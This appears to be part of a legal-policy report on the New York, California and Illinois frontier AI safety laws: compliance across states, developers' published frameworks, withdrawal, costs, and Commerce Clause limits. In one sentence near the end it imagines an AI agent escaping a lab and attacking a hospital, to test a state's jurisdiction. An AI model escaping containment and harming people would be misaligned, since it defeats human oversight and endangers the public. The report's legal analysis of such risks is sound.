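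A model release is just as hard to divide by state. Developers usually train one version and offer it nationwide, and much of the model's safety behavior comes from that training. A company can vary filters or features by customer location, but it tests the underlying model once. Skipping the tests for Texas customers would not reduce its work if New York required a summary of the same tests.

No state has the strictest rule on every point. New York and Illinois have the shortest deadline for incident reports, only New York asks for frameworks "in detail", and only Illinois requires an audit. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that the European Union's rules cover more models and a wider set of harms than any state law. A compliance program built to the strictest rule on each point would therefore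 combine parts of several laws.

Such a program creates legal risk as well as administrative work. The attorneys general of California and New York can also enforce a promise that a company writes with Illinois's auditors in mind. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to keep the shared document general, even when the engineers do more than it promises.

Once a company publishes a detail for one state, it can't keep that detail secret from readers in another. In California, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) allows a developer to remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from its published documents, but the developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) reported that protecting trade secrets was one of the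 harder questions for companies.

Filings are much easier to separate by state. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), for example, lists a duty to send summaries of internal-use risk to California's Office of Emergency Services. A company can send each agency a separate form on a separate schedule, though all the forms will draw on the same records.

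| Duty | Can a company handle it state by state? |
|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Hardly, because the published promises govern shared weights, staff and models |
| Transparency report | Hardly, if the company releases one model nationwide |
| Internal-use risk summaries | Yes for the filing, but the risk assessments behind it are the same |
| Incident reports | Yes for the form and deadline, but the company needs one system to detect incidents |
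| Registration and fees | Yes, and only New York and Illinois require them |
| Independent audit | Only Illinois requires it, but the auditor examines work done elsewhere |
| Employee notices | Yes, although one notice for all staff may be simpler |

### What five developers have published

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a compliance document separate from their voluntary safety policy. OpenAI (2026) published its compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May and said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the basis for managing the most serious risks. The new document serves as both its framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, a risk that the European code lists and the state laws don't.

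The document names California and the European Union but not New York or Illinois, whose laws had not taken effect. It describes the California and EU laws as examples of those it is meant to satisfy, so OpenAI could use it in the other states too. It makes a subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with California's act "for covered models in the United States". OpenAI thus does not distinguish between models offered in California and models offered elsewhere in the country.

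Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it said would cover SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, remains voluntary. In the announcement, Anthropic described the act as binding on companies that build the most powerful AI systems "in California", but the statute has no such limit.

Google, unlike the other two companies, does not appear to have a separate compliance framework. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the fourth version of a policy first published in May 2024. Its scope section covers frontier models regardless of location or state law, and the overview's only reference to SB 53 is a footnote link to Anthropic's announcement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research organization GovAI, tentatively welcomes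 the apparent lack of a separate framework and considers it unnecessary for the other two companies to have one. The post also criticizes Google's framework for leaving most judgments to the company, with little outside accountability.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced the company's Advanced AI Scaling Framework in April. Meta applies the framework to all its frontier releases, whether it publishes the weights, sells API access or keeps the model closed. The announcement also introduced Safety & Preparedness Reports, which include much of the same information as the statutes' transparency reports, but it mentions no state law.

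xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed course within six months. xAI (2025) last updated its framework two days before SB 53 took effect, stated that it complied with the act, and quoted the act's definition of catastrophic risk. The version that xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30 drops both the statement and the definition. It borrows its terms from the European code and refers only to "applicable laws and regulations".

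xAI's June version is also less specific than its December version. In December, xAI said it would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and gave dishonest answers less than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. The June version mentions risk tiers and thresholds but gives no numbers. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds. The June version also omits the reasons that the act requires for a material change, though xAI could have published them separately.

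None of the three laws requires a framework to cite the statute, so a company doesn't breach them by leaving out California. Keeping two documents matters more, because a company that labels one as its legal framework can argue that its promises in the other are voluntary. Google has less room to make that argument. A company with two documents could still break the law by making a false statement about catastrophic risk in either one.

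### A disputed release and the problem of checking

In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that it believed it had complied and that a passage in the model's safety report only clarified ambiguous wording in its Preparedness Framework. California's Department of Justice would not confirm or deny an investigation. There is no public official finding that any developer has violated SB 53.

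The dispute was over the meaning of a document that OpenAI had written for itself. Laws that let companies set their own thresholds share this weakness, because vague wording makes a breach harder to prove. OpenAI published its separate compliance framework three months later, and a similar complaint today would have to show that the company had broken a promise in that framework or made a misleading statement.

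Outsiders can check only what a company publishes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The complaint about OpenAI is an example of this dependence.

Illinois's audits are the most direct answer to this objection, but they don't begin until 2028. California will provide more limited information sooner. Its Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on safety incidents from January 2027, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. The report will combine and anonymize the incidents, so readers may learn how many the office reviewed but not which company was responsible.

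### Withdrawing from a state

Online companies sometimes leave a state over its laws. In August 2025 the social network Bluesky blocked users in Mississippi after the Supreme Court declined to suspend a law that required platforms to verify users' ages and get parental consent for minors. Violations carried fines of up to $10,000 each, and Bluesky said that its small team couldn't spare the resources to build the necessary systems. Pornhub blocked users in Utah in 2023 and Texas in 2024 over age-verification laws, but stayed in Louisiana, where residents could prove their age with a state digital ID.

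Some companies withhold a feature instead of a whole service. In 2018 Google did not offer people in Illinois and Texas, which have biometric privacy laws, a feature that matched selfies with faces in paintings. A developer that releases open weights can try something similar through its license. Meta's license for its image-reading Llama 3.2 models gave no rights to people and companies based in the European Union. A license that excluded New Yorkers would help a developer argue that it hadn't deployed the model in New York, though people there might still run copies.

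The closest precedent from an AI developer is OpenAI's withdrawal of ChatGPT from Italy in the spring of 2023, after the Italian privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and controls. OpenAI was responding to an order, whereas the regulators in New York and Illinois have no express power to block a model.

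The frontier laws give companies much less reason to leave a state than Mississippi's law gave Bluesky, which would have had to check the age of every user there and avoided that work by blocking the state. A frontier developer that left New York would still need a framework, transparency reports and an incident-reporting system for California and Illinois. It would avoid only a registration filing and a share of the regulator's costs. Leaving Illinois would help more, because it would strengthen the company's case against the audit. Blocking customers in California would achieve almost nothing for OpenAI or Anthropic, because both make their safety decisions there.

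The lost sales would be large by comparison. If the hypothetical San Francisco company sold only to Americans, in proportion to population, its $2 billion in revenue would include roughly $115 million a year from New York and about $75 million from Illinois. Its profit on those sales would be smaller, but still probably far more than the price of an audit. Business customers would add to the loss, because a national bank with a Chicago office is unlikely to buy a model that its Chicago staff can't use.

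No frontier developer is known to have withdrawn a model from California because of SB 53, but the threat of withdrawal still appears in the debate over federal law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a December panel where Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, warned that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most and could lead some services to leave. As an example of conflicting rules, he cited laws that require age checks while restricting the personal data needed to make them. The three frontier laws contain no such conflict, and they exempt smaller companies from the fines and the heaviest duties.

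### Whether three similar laws make a national standard

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have established "a de facto national compliance standard", because developers will offer the same models in those states and everywhere else. The published frameworks support part of this claim. Google, Meta and OpenAI don't offer weaker frameworks to customers in states without a law, and Texans can read the same documents as Californians.

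However, the laws may not have caused this uniform behavior. Anthropic and Google published safety policies before any of the three states had acted. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Bloomberg Law that the companies SB 53 covers "are basically already doing these things". CSIS likewise concludes that the strictest state proposals failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law.

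Better evidence would be a change that a company made because of one state's law and then applied where no law required it. The separate compliance frameworks are weak evidence of this, since Anthropic says much of its own evolved from practices it had followed for years. A stronger example would be a company that had published nothing before SB 53 and then adopted a detailed framework for all its models, or one that kept a new practice after the state repealed the law behind it.

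Anthropic claims a more modest effect for the laws, saying they stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improve or competition grows. This is plausible, but xAI's June framework suggests a company can still make its commitments vaguer.

Illinois's audits will be the best test of whether state laws set a national standard. A company that hired an auditor for all its models, including those with no link to Illinois, would be following one state's rule nationally. If companies limited the audits to models they sold in Illinois, the case that state laws set a national standard would look weaker for the most expensive duty. The published summaries should show which models the auditors examined.

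State laws that follow the shared template can still differ. DWT advises companies to plan separately for each state's agency, audit and whistleblower rules. CSIS found that the state, European and voluntary frameworks it compared are broadly similar in how they govern a model but differ in which models, companies and harms they cover. It also found that state bills are inconsistent on outside evaluation. A Michigan bill would require it, as Illinois does, while a Massachusetts bill would only ask companies to disclose whether they used it.

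Enforcement powers also vary by state. If a company violates its safety framework in a way that endangers people in Texas, California's attorney general may be able to sue for a penalty, but Texas's attorney general can't sue under any of these laws.

### What companies and trade groups want

Most of the companies and groups in this debate say they want uniform rules. They disagree about how strict the rules should be and whether states should write their own in the meantime.

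Anthropic is the clearest supporter of the state laws among the large developers. *Anthropic Backs SB 53* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the company endorsed the bill before the governor signed it, while saying it preferred federal rules. Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would require published frameworks and system cards, protect whistleblowers, and cover only the largest developers. It also backed Illinois's bill, which its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, said would help set a baseline for every leading developer, according to the law firm Akerman.

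OpenAI became more supportive of state legislation. It gave SB 53 only soft support and warned that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation, according to the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research center. By the time Illinois was considering SB 315, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, told *WIRED* that the company's policy now centered on passing a series of similar state laws. Akerman suggests that OpenAI may prefer uniform standards while Congress fails to act. The strategy also makes sense for a company that already has a compliance program, since each additional similar law adds little to its costs.

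Meta has mostly opposed state rules. *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), part of an assessment of AI companies by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, records that Meta lobbied against SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Meta also opposed the RAISE Act through groups including Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and CCIA, and called for federal preemption of state AI laws. But like OpenAI, it signaled soft support for SB 53. xAI took no public position on SB 53 but later sued to block Colorado's broader AI law.

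Google's position is less clear. On the morning of the Illinois House vote on SB 315, Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, urged legislators to reject the bill, complaining that it would expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors". Partners may not agree with every letter the group sends, so this is weak evidence of Google's own view. The House passed the bill 110 to 0.

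Other trade groups made a similar objection. CCIA argued that Illinois had no infrastructure, standards or qualified evaluators for the audits it was about to require, and wanted the state to study the idea first, as Virginia and Connecticut had done. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, said auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without national standards. Akerman agrees that this is a substantial concern, because AI safety auditing has no widely recognized certification. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that an auditing market was developing and included large accounting firms. Illinois left about 18 months between the signing and the first audit duties, and California's new standards for auditors could help address the lack of standards.

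Didech himself said of state regulation, "The states shouldn't be doing this," but added that laws like his made federal action more likely. Schruers told the December panel that preemption was not a goal "for its own sake" and that companies needed a harmonized national approach. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center answered that Congress should match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, agreed that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he plans to reintroduce a state bill on safety protocols and incident reports. Schruers, Butler and Fiefia did not expect Congress to enact a comprehensive law within a year.

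### What the laws cost

The largest figure in the debate comes from Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the tech trade group CCIA, who estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which Wagener expects because businesses would adopt AI faster, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

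Federal taxes take roughly 17 percent of national output, so an extra $561 billion in revenue implies about $3.3 trillion in additional output. The estimate holds only if state laws would slow AI adoption considerably, faster adoption would raise productivity soon enough to matter by 2035, and the government would tax the gains at roughly the usual rate. A modest overestimate of the slowdown would inflate the figure by hundreds of billions of dollars.

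The estimate also concerns the federal budget rather than developers' spending, and it covers state AI laws in general, including rules on hiring and chatbots. Wagener made it before New York replaced its act and before Illinois passed one. It therefore doesn't measure what a framework, an incident report or an audit costs a developer, which a court would want to know if a developer claimed that frontier laws burden interstate commerce.

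No independent study appears to have measured the cost of the three laws. Ji's remark suggests that SB 53 added little for companies that already published safety policies, apart from legal review and the risk of penalties. The Illinois audit could cost much more, especially if few firms are qualified to do it, but no company has yet bought one under the act.

CCIA and its critics also count state AI laws differently. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* gives nearly the same totals, 1,136 and 136, but reports that only 26 of the enacted laws regulated private companies' development or use of AI. It also cites a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, which found that only 33 of the 276 state AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 (12 percent) regulated private development or use. Most of the others had different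 purposes, such as funding research, setting up task forces or extending existing criminal laws to AI-generated images.

These numbers weaken the claim that companies face hundreds of conflicting rulebooks, since bills that never pass impose no duties and most of those that do pass apply to someone other than frontier developers. But a count gives a narrow rule about health insurance the same weight as SB 53, which affects models that people use in every state. The burden on a frontier developer depends less on how many AI laws the states pass than on whether the few that apply to it continue to impose the same requirements.

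## The constitutional limit on regulating conduct in other states

The New York, Illinois and California laws regulate work a developer does elsewhere, such as guarding a model's weights in Virginia. Even if a statute clearly covers the developer and the court has jurisdiction over it, the developer can object that the Constitution doesn't let one state govern conduct in another. Unlike the presumption against extraterritoriality, this limit applies even when the legislature clearly says that its law covers conduct in other states.

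The Constitution does not explicitly limit a state's power to regulate conduct in other states. The Supreme Court has derived the limit mostly from the dormant Commerce Clause, in cases about milk, corporate takeovers, beer and pork. In 2023 the Court rejected the broadest version of the rule, and lower courts are still working out what remains.

### From Vermont milk to Connecticut beer

In the early 1930s, New York set minimum prices that dealers had to pay farmers for milk. About 30 percent of New York City's supply came from other states, so the law also barred dealers from selling out-of-state milk if they had paid less than the New York minimum for it. G.A.F. Seelig, a dealer that bought milk from a creamery in Vermont, refused to comply and sued. Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote for the Supreme Court in *Baldwin v. G.A.F. Seelig, Inc.* (1935) that New York had "no power to project its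 legislation into Vermont" by regulating the price paid there.

Lawyers still quote that sentence, but most of the opinion concerns protectionism. Cardozo objected that the law worked like a customs duty, shielding New York's farmers from cheaper competitors. The state argued that underpaid farmers would skimp on sanitation, but he found this link too remote. He said New York could pursue clean milk directly, by requiring certificates from Vermont's farmers and turning away milk produced without the necessary safeguards. A state that wants safety documents from a developer elsewhere can rely on that passage.

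Illinois lost the next important case, *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), in the Supreme Court. Its takeover law required anyone making a public offer for the shares of certain companies to register the offer and wait 20 days, during which a state official could call a hearing and block an unfair offer. The law covered a company if Illinois residents held 10 percent of its shares, or if it met two of three conditions: a principal office in Illinois, incorporation there, and a tenth of its capital there. MITE, a Delaware corporation with its main office in Connecticut, offered $28 a share for Chicago Rivet & Machine, an Illinois company with only 27 percent of its shareholders living in the state.

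Four justices would have struck down the law because it directly regulated sales between people outside Illinois. They pointed out that it could block an offer even if no shareholder lived there. In their view, a state could not apply its law to commerce wholly outside its borders "whether or not the commerce has effects within the State". A majority agreed only that the law's burdens on interstate commerce outweighed its local benefits, so the four justices' broader rule did not bind other courts.

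Five Supreme Court justices adopted that statement in *Healy v. The Beer Institute* (1989). People in Connecticut had been crossing the border to buy cheaper beer, so the state required out-of-state brewers to affirm that their Connecticut prices were no higher than their prices in Massachusetts, New York and Rhode Island. The Court held that Connecticut was controlling sales in other states, because a brewer could no longer set a price in Massachusetts without considering what it would then have to charge in Connecticut. It also held that the law discriminated against interstate commerce by exempting brewers that sold only in Connecticut.

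The justices also considered what would happen if many states passed similar laws. If each state tied its beer price to the lowest price in the country, the states together would override local pricing everywhere. Challengers of state AI laws similarly ask what would happen if all fifty states wrote rules for training models.

### An Indiana rule for factories elsewhere

After *Healy*, some lower courts treated direct regulation of out-of-state commerce as almost automatically invalid. *Legato Vapors, LLC v. Cook* (2017) is the most relevant of these decisions to the AI laws because it came from the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Illinois.

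Indiana had required a permit for every maker of e-cigarette liquid sold in the state, wherever its factory was. An applicant had to mix and bottle in a "clean room" that followed Indiana's rules for commercial kitchens, and consent to inspections. It also needed a five-year contract with a security firm that met specific conditions, including employing a certified rolling steel fire door technician. Only one firm in the country qualified, and it was in Indiana. That firm accepted six manufacturers as clients, four of them from Indiana, although more than a hundred had been selling in the state.

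The court noted that this looked like protectionism but decided the case on territorial grounds. It accepted that Indiana could require child-proof packaging, ingredient labels and pure ingredients for anything sold there, and could regulate factories inside the state. Indiana could not tell a factory in another state which sinks and cleansers to use or whom to hire as guards. The judges found no appellate decision allowing comparable regulation of out-of-state factories. The court also struck down the inspections insofar as they enforced the factory rules, but left open whether Indiana could carry out other audits, such as testing samples of the liquid.

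The risk of conflicting rules strengthened the manufacturers' case. Indiana replied that few states had regulated e-liquids yet, but the court thought a young market made future conflict more likely. The court did not require the manufacturers to show that state laws already conflicted.

### What the pork case rejected

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that also affected production in other states. The law, Proposition 12, bans the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small for them to lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around, or from the offspring of those pigs. California imports almost all its pork, so farmers in other states bear most of the cost.

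The producers conceded that the law treated Californian and out-of-state farmers alike, but argued that the milk and beer cases had created an "almost per se" rule against any state law with the practical effect of controlling commerce elsewhere. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, replied that each of the earlier laws had favored the state's own producers or consumers over outsiders, and that the Court's remarks about practical effects concerned laws of that kind. He added that nearly every state law has some effect beyond the state's borders, so the producers' rule would threaten many laws that courts have long accepted. The four justices who dissented in part agreed with him on this point but disagreed about whether the producers had shown a substantial burden on commerce.

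Gorsuch noted that courts must sometimes decide where one state's authority ends and another's begins. In a footnote quoted by the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, he described the statute in the Illinois takeover case as one that "directly regulated out-of-state transactions by those with no connection to the State". Proposition 12 was different because it covered only products that companies chose to sell in California.

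The same footnote mentions a view that the takeover case was less about commerce than about "the territorial limits of state authority under the Constitution's horizontal separation of powers", as quoted on Election Law Blog. Horizontal separation of powers means the division of authority among the states as equals. Gorsuch left open whether that principle would invalidate such a law, and the Volokh Conspiracy post raises the question of what, if anything, the Court thinks is wrong with directly regulating out-of-state transactions.

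Dynar (2023), in *Extraterritorial state statutes and the emerging horizontal separation of powers doctrine*, an article for the Pacific Legal Foundation, found arguments in the opinions that opponents of state regulation could use in later lawsuits. According to the Federalist Society, Justice Brett Kavanaugh also suggested relying on the constitutional provisions that restrict state taxes on imports, protect citizens of other states from unequal treatment, and require states to respect one another's laws and judgments. A developer challenging an AI law today would probably include several of these theories in its complaint, since the Court has not said which part of the Constitution sets the limit.

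Ross also makes Legato harder to apply. Indiana's law in Legato and Proposition 12 in Ross both covered producers because their goods were sold in the state, and both dictated how those producers worked in other states. The Seventh Circuit distinguished the product from the factory, but the size of a pig's pen is a condition on the farm and can't be detected in the meat. Indiana imposed its rules on the manufacturer and claimed a right to inspect the plant, whereas Proposition 12 barred the sale of certain meat. Legato's outcome may well survive, since Indiana's law in practice favored an Indiana firm, but its reasoning, which did not depend on discrimination, is less secure.

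### Rulings since the pork case

In Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison (2025), the federal appeals court for Minnesota and several neighboring states struck down a Minnesota law that limited price increases on certain drugs. The state was trying to control the price of manufacturers' sales to wholesalers outside Minnesota. It argued that, after Ross, this kind of challenge could succeed only if the law discriminated. According to *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memorandum by the law firm Arnold & Porter for the American Innovators Network, an industry group, the court held that no discrimination was necessary when a state controlled the price of transactions wholly outside its borders.

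None of the AI laws sets a price, and the firm is unsure whether the ruling applies to other kinds of regulation. A developer could still cite the case to show that the territorial rule survived Ross in some form.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, took a different view of a safety law in National Shooting Sports Foundation v. James (2025). It rejected a trade group's challenge to a New York statute that lets the state and injured people sue gun companies whose unlawful or unreasonable conduct endangers the public in New York. The statute also requires gun companies to use reasonable controls to keep their products from being sold or used unlawfully in the state. Like the RAISE Act, it regulates the internal practices of companies that may be located elsewhere in order to prevent danger inside the state. But the trade group challenged the whole statute before it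 had been applied to a particular company, so a manufacturer could still argue that a specific application exceeds the constitutional limit.

Two decisions from the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, suggest how far a state's authority over its own residents and businesses goes. In Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's (2015), decided before Ross, the court struck down the part of a California law that made sellers living in California pay artists a royalty on resales in other states. In Flynt v. Bonta (2025), it upheld California's limits on the stakes that owners of licensed card rooms may hold in casinos elsewhere. California therefore has strong authority over decisions OpenAI and Anthropic make in San Francisco, but their having headquarters there would not necessarily let the state govern a sale between Texas and Florida.

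### Frazier's case against state rules on training

*Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (Frazier, 2025), testimony to a House subcommittee, makes one of the most developed arguments that some state AI laws go too far. Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas School of Law, argued that every state has equal authority, which ends at its border, however large its economy. A developer can't feasibly train fifty versions of a frontier model, because one training run can take months and enormous amounts of computing. If one state changes how a company trains its model, it therefore changes the model for everyone, including people who can't vote in that state.

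Frazier also tried to distinguish the pork case. He argued that Proposition 12 did not force farmers to change their whole production process and left the product itself unchanged. "Whereas a pig is a pig," he wrote, a model trained to one state's requirements would differ from a model trained to another's. He would leave regulation of frontier model development to Congress and let states regulate how people use the models within their borders.

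In *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, Frazier treats a statement by the RAISE Act's sponsor as an admission that New York was trying to regulate beyond its borders. The sponsor had said that the act would keep everyone in the city, state, country and world safe from extreme risks. Frazier acknowledges that courts and scholars disagree about which part of the Constitution forbids such regulation, and that the line between permissible regulation and overreach is hard to draw.

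His argument is a poor fit for the laws as enacted. He testified eleven days before Newsom signed SB 53 and six months before New York replaced the RAISE Act. None of the three current laws specifies how a developer must train a model, and a company could publish its framework and report incidents without altering a training run. A company might change its training to avoid reporting an embarrassing test result, but that would be its own choice.

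Frazier's reading of Ross is also open to challenge. The Court discussed farmers keeping separate herds for California when it considered the burden on commerce, not when it rejected a near-automatic ban on state laws that control commerce elsewhere. The difficulty of training separate models therefore better supports an argument about the burden on commerce than one about territorial reach. The objection that a state's law affects people who can't vote there applied equally to farmers outside California, but the Court did not strike down Proposition 12. Gorsuch pointed out that Congress could override California's law. Frazier denies that silence from Congress lets states act on matters of national importance, but the Court left Proposition 12 in force even though Congress had not acted on farmers' requests for a federal rule.

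A state has an interest in protecting its own residents, who are also in danger, even if its legislators hope to protect the whole world. Still, the state's lawyers would be wise to emphasize its residents, because a majority of the Supreme Court held in the Illinois takeover case that Illinois had no legitimate interest in protecting shareholders who lived elsewhere.

In a reply that concerns the internet more broadly, law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh argue that the validity of a state law on online activity should depend partly on whether a service can reliably tell which state a user is in. A service that can do this can follow New York's law for users in New York and ignore it for everyone else. They first made the argument before the pork decision, and in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* they contend that the decision supports it.

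A company that hosts its own model can usually locate its users well enough to apply different filters in New York and Texas. Location checks don't help it follow a framework that covers the model's weights, because the same weights serve every state and can't be secured for New York alone. They do let it stop serving New York, and Ross treats withdrawal as one of the options open to a producer. Developers that publish weights can't separate users by state, so Goldsmith and Volokh's test would make it harder to justify applying a state's law to them.

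### Developing, deploying and operating

New York's constitutional authority differs greatly across the activities described by the three verbs in its act. The table lists the main situations and the closest precedent for each.

| What links the model to the state | Closest precedent | Strength of the state's authority |
|---|---|---|
| The company trains it there | Legato, which left Indiana free to regulate factories in the state | Strong |
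| The company runs it on servers there | The same part of Legato | Strong |
| The company sells access there | Ross | Strong for conditions on the model it sells |
| The company sells access there, and the state regulates how it trains the model elsewhere | Ross favors the state, Legato the company | Unsettled |
| Someone else runs a copy there | The takeover case, as Ross describes it | Doubtful if the company has no other link |
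| None, because the company trains and uses it elsewhere | The takeover case | Weak |

An Arnold & Porter memorandum concludes that states are on "relatively firm ground" when they regulate AI that companies develop, deploy or sell within their borders, even though the firm's client had an interest in hearing that state AI laws were vulnerable. The harder problems arise when a state relies on a small local connection to regulate work done elsewhere.

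If a company does most of a model's training in Texas and finishes it in Buffalo, New York can clearly regulate the Buffalo team. The RAISE Act would also require a large developer to describe how it protects the unreleased weights, including copies in Texas. New York could justify this by arguing that protecting only the Buffalo copy would be useless, because anyone who stole the Texas copy would have the same model. A court would probably accept that argument for a model partly made in New York, but it might not if the only work done there was by one employee for an afternoon.

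For a model on sale in New York, the state can rely on the company's choice to sell there, as California did with pork. Proposition 12 keeps pork that violates it out of the market, while the RAISE Act imposes duties on the company and fines it for breaking them. But the duties for that model depend on its link to New York, and the company can avoid them by ending the link, which weakens any argument that the act directly regulates a firm in San Francisco.

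If Illinois went further and required every model sold in the state to undergo a particular kind of safety training, Frazier's argument would be much stronger. A federal judge in Chicago would have to decide whether Legato, which bars Indiana from dictating how an out-of-state factory makes its product, still controls after Ross. Illinois could reduce the legal risk by regulating the result instead, for example by banning the sale of any model that helps users build biological weapons and letting developers decide how to prevent it. Such a ban would resemble the purity standards that the Seventh Circuit said Indiana could impose.

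New York's discarded ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk was far stricter than the current act. But because it regulated what companies could release in New York, it would have raised fewer territorial problems than a mild rule about training methods.

New York's position is weaker when someone else brings a model into the state. The Paris company that posted its weights online never chose to sell anything in New York, and Gorsuch relied on companies' choice to sell in a state when he distinguished Proposition 12 from the takeover law. In Legato, the court was troubled that Indiana could penalize a manufacturer whose liquid reached Indiana shops unintentionally, and that the manufacturer would need an almost foolproof promise from its distributors to avoid the penalty. Arnold & Porter raises the same concern about a state regulating any AI tool "used" there, even if the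 developer had no control over how it arrived.

New York's best argument for applying its law to out-of-state developers is that the danger is inside its borders. That would support requiring a Tennessee lab to report an attack on a New York hospital by an AI agent that escaped from the lab, even if the lab had never done business in New York. It would hardly support requiring the lab to have published a safety framework before the attack.

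California and Illinois face the constitutional question most directly if a court reads their laws literally, because their general duties would then cover the Tennessee lab before any accident. A judge would probably avoid the question by interpreting the laws more narrowly. Otherwise, the states would have to argue that a possible future disaster is enough of a local effect. Ross, as Arnold & Porter quote it, suggests that a state has less authority over conduct elsewhere that neither harms people in the state nor is intended to. The opinion doesn't address an unlikely event that could kill thousands of people in the state. The older cases are little help because they concerned milk prices, beer prices and share sales.

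### Disclosure and rules about how to build a model

A duty to provide information about work in another state is usually easier to defend than a rule about how to do the work. Cardozo's milk opinion allowed New York to demand certificates from Vermont's farmers while forbidding it to regulate their prices. In the takeover case, the four justices who objected to Illinois's reach distinguished older state securities laws, which required sellers to file information about securities issued in other states. The justices considered those laws valid because they regulated only sales inside the state.

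Two rulings on labels, which the Seventh Circuit contrasted with Indiana's factory rules, also suggest that states can require disclosure. The Second Circuit upheld Vermont's requirement for labels on light bulbs containing mercury, even though manufacturers might have to change production and distribution systems or use the labels nationwide. Another federal appeals court held that Ohio's rules for milk labels did not unconstitutionally regulate producers in other states. Frazier would also let states specify "disclosure obligations in particular contexts".

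A disclosure law can still exceed the constitutional limit. The Illinois takeover act consisted largely of filing and notice requirements, but its greatest weakness was that a state official could use them to stop a sale between people in other states. New York's and Illinois's registration sections require a filing before a company offers its model. Neither regulator can refuse the filing or block the model, so registration looks more like the securities filings than the takeover act.

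Most of the three laws' duties fall on the safer side of this line. A transparency report accompanies a model like a label on a light bulb. Incident reporting rules require a company to say what went wrong but don't prescribe a repair. The risk of contradictory orders, which counted against Indiana, is also small, because a company that reports within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. Disclosure laws can still be challenged under the First Amendment because they compel companies to speak, but that objection doesn't depend on where the company is.

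The duty to follow one's own framework is a harder case. If a company breaks its own rule for copying model weights at a Virginia data center, it could argue that New York is regulating security there, much as Indiana regulated security in other states' factories. New York could reply that the company wrote the rule, and that the state is only enforcing a public promise about a model the company sells to New Yorkers. Cardozo's opinion recognized a state's power to protect its residents from deception in the sale of goods. New York's argument is strong when the promise concerns a model sold there, but it would be weaker if the model had no link to the state enforcing the promise.

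Illinois's audit duty is the most exposed to constitutional challenge of the requirements enacted so far. The auditors will mostly examine work done in other states, and the Seventh Circuit has objected both to Indiana's inspections of out-of-state factories and to its demand that manufacturers hire outside security firms. A developer could sue in federal court before its first audit was due, without waiting for Illinois's attorney general to sue in state court. MITE sued in federal court in Chicago on the day it made its takeover offer.

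Illinois would have several answers. Its auditors check whether a company has kept its own commitments and made the required disclosures, whereas Indiana's inspectors enforced rules that the state had no power to impose. The court struck down Indiana's inspections because of those rules and left room for other kinds of audit. Illinois also lets a company choose any independent auditor in the country, so it doesn't steer work to local firms. And Proposition 12, which the Supreme Court upheld, depends on certifiers who visit farms outside California, although the Court did not rule on that system.

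These answers would probably be enough to justify an audit of a model that the company sells in Illinois. An audit of a model that the company keeps in Texas would be much harder to justify, because Illinois could not point to a sale in the state or to a promise that its residents relied on when buying.

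## Discrimination against other states and burdens on interstate commerce

A state law can violate the dormant Commerce Clause even if it regulates only what happens inside the state. A law that favors local interests over outsiders is almost always invalid. One that treats everyone alike can still fail, though rarely, if its burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits. In the three AI laws, only a few words in New York's act are open to the discrimination objection. The burden objection could apply to any of the laws' duties, most likely Illinois's audit requirement.

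### New York's exemption for its own universities

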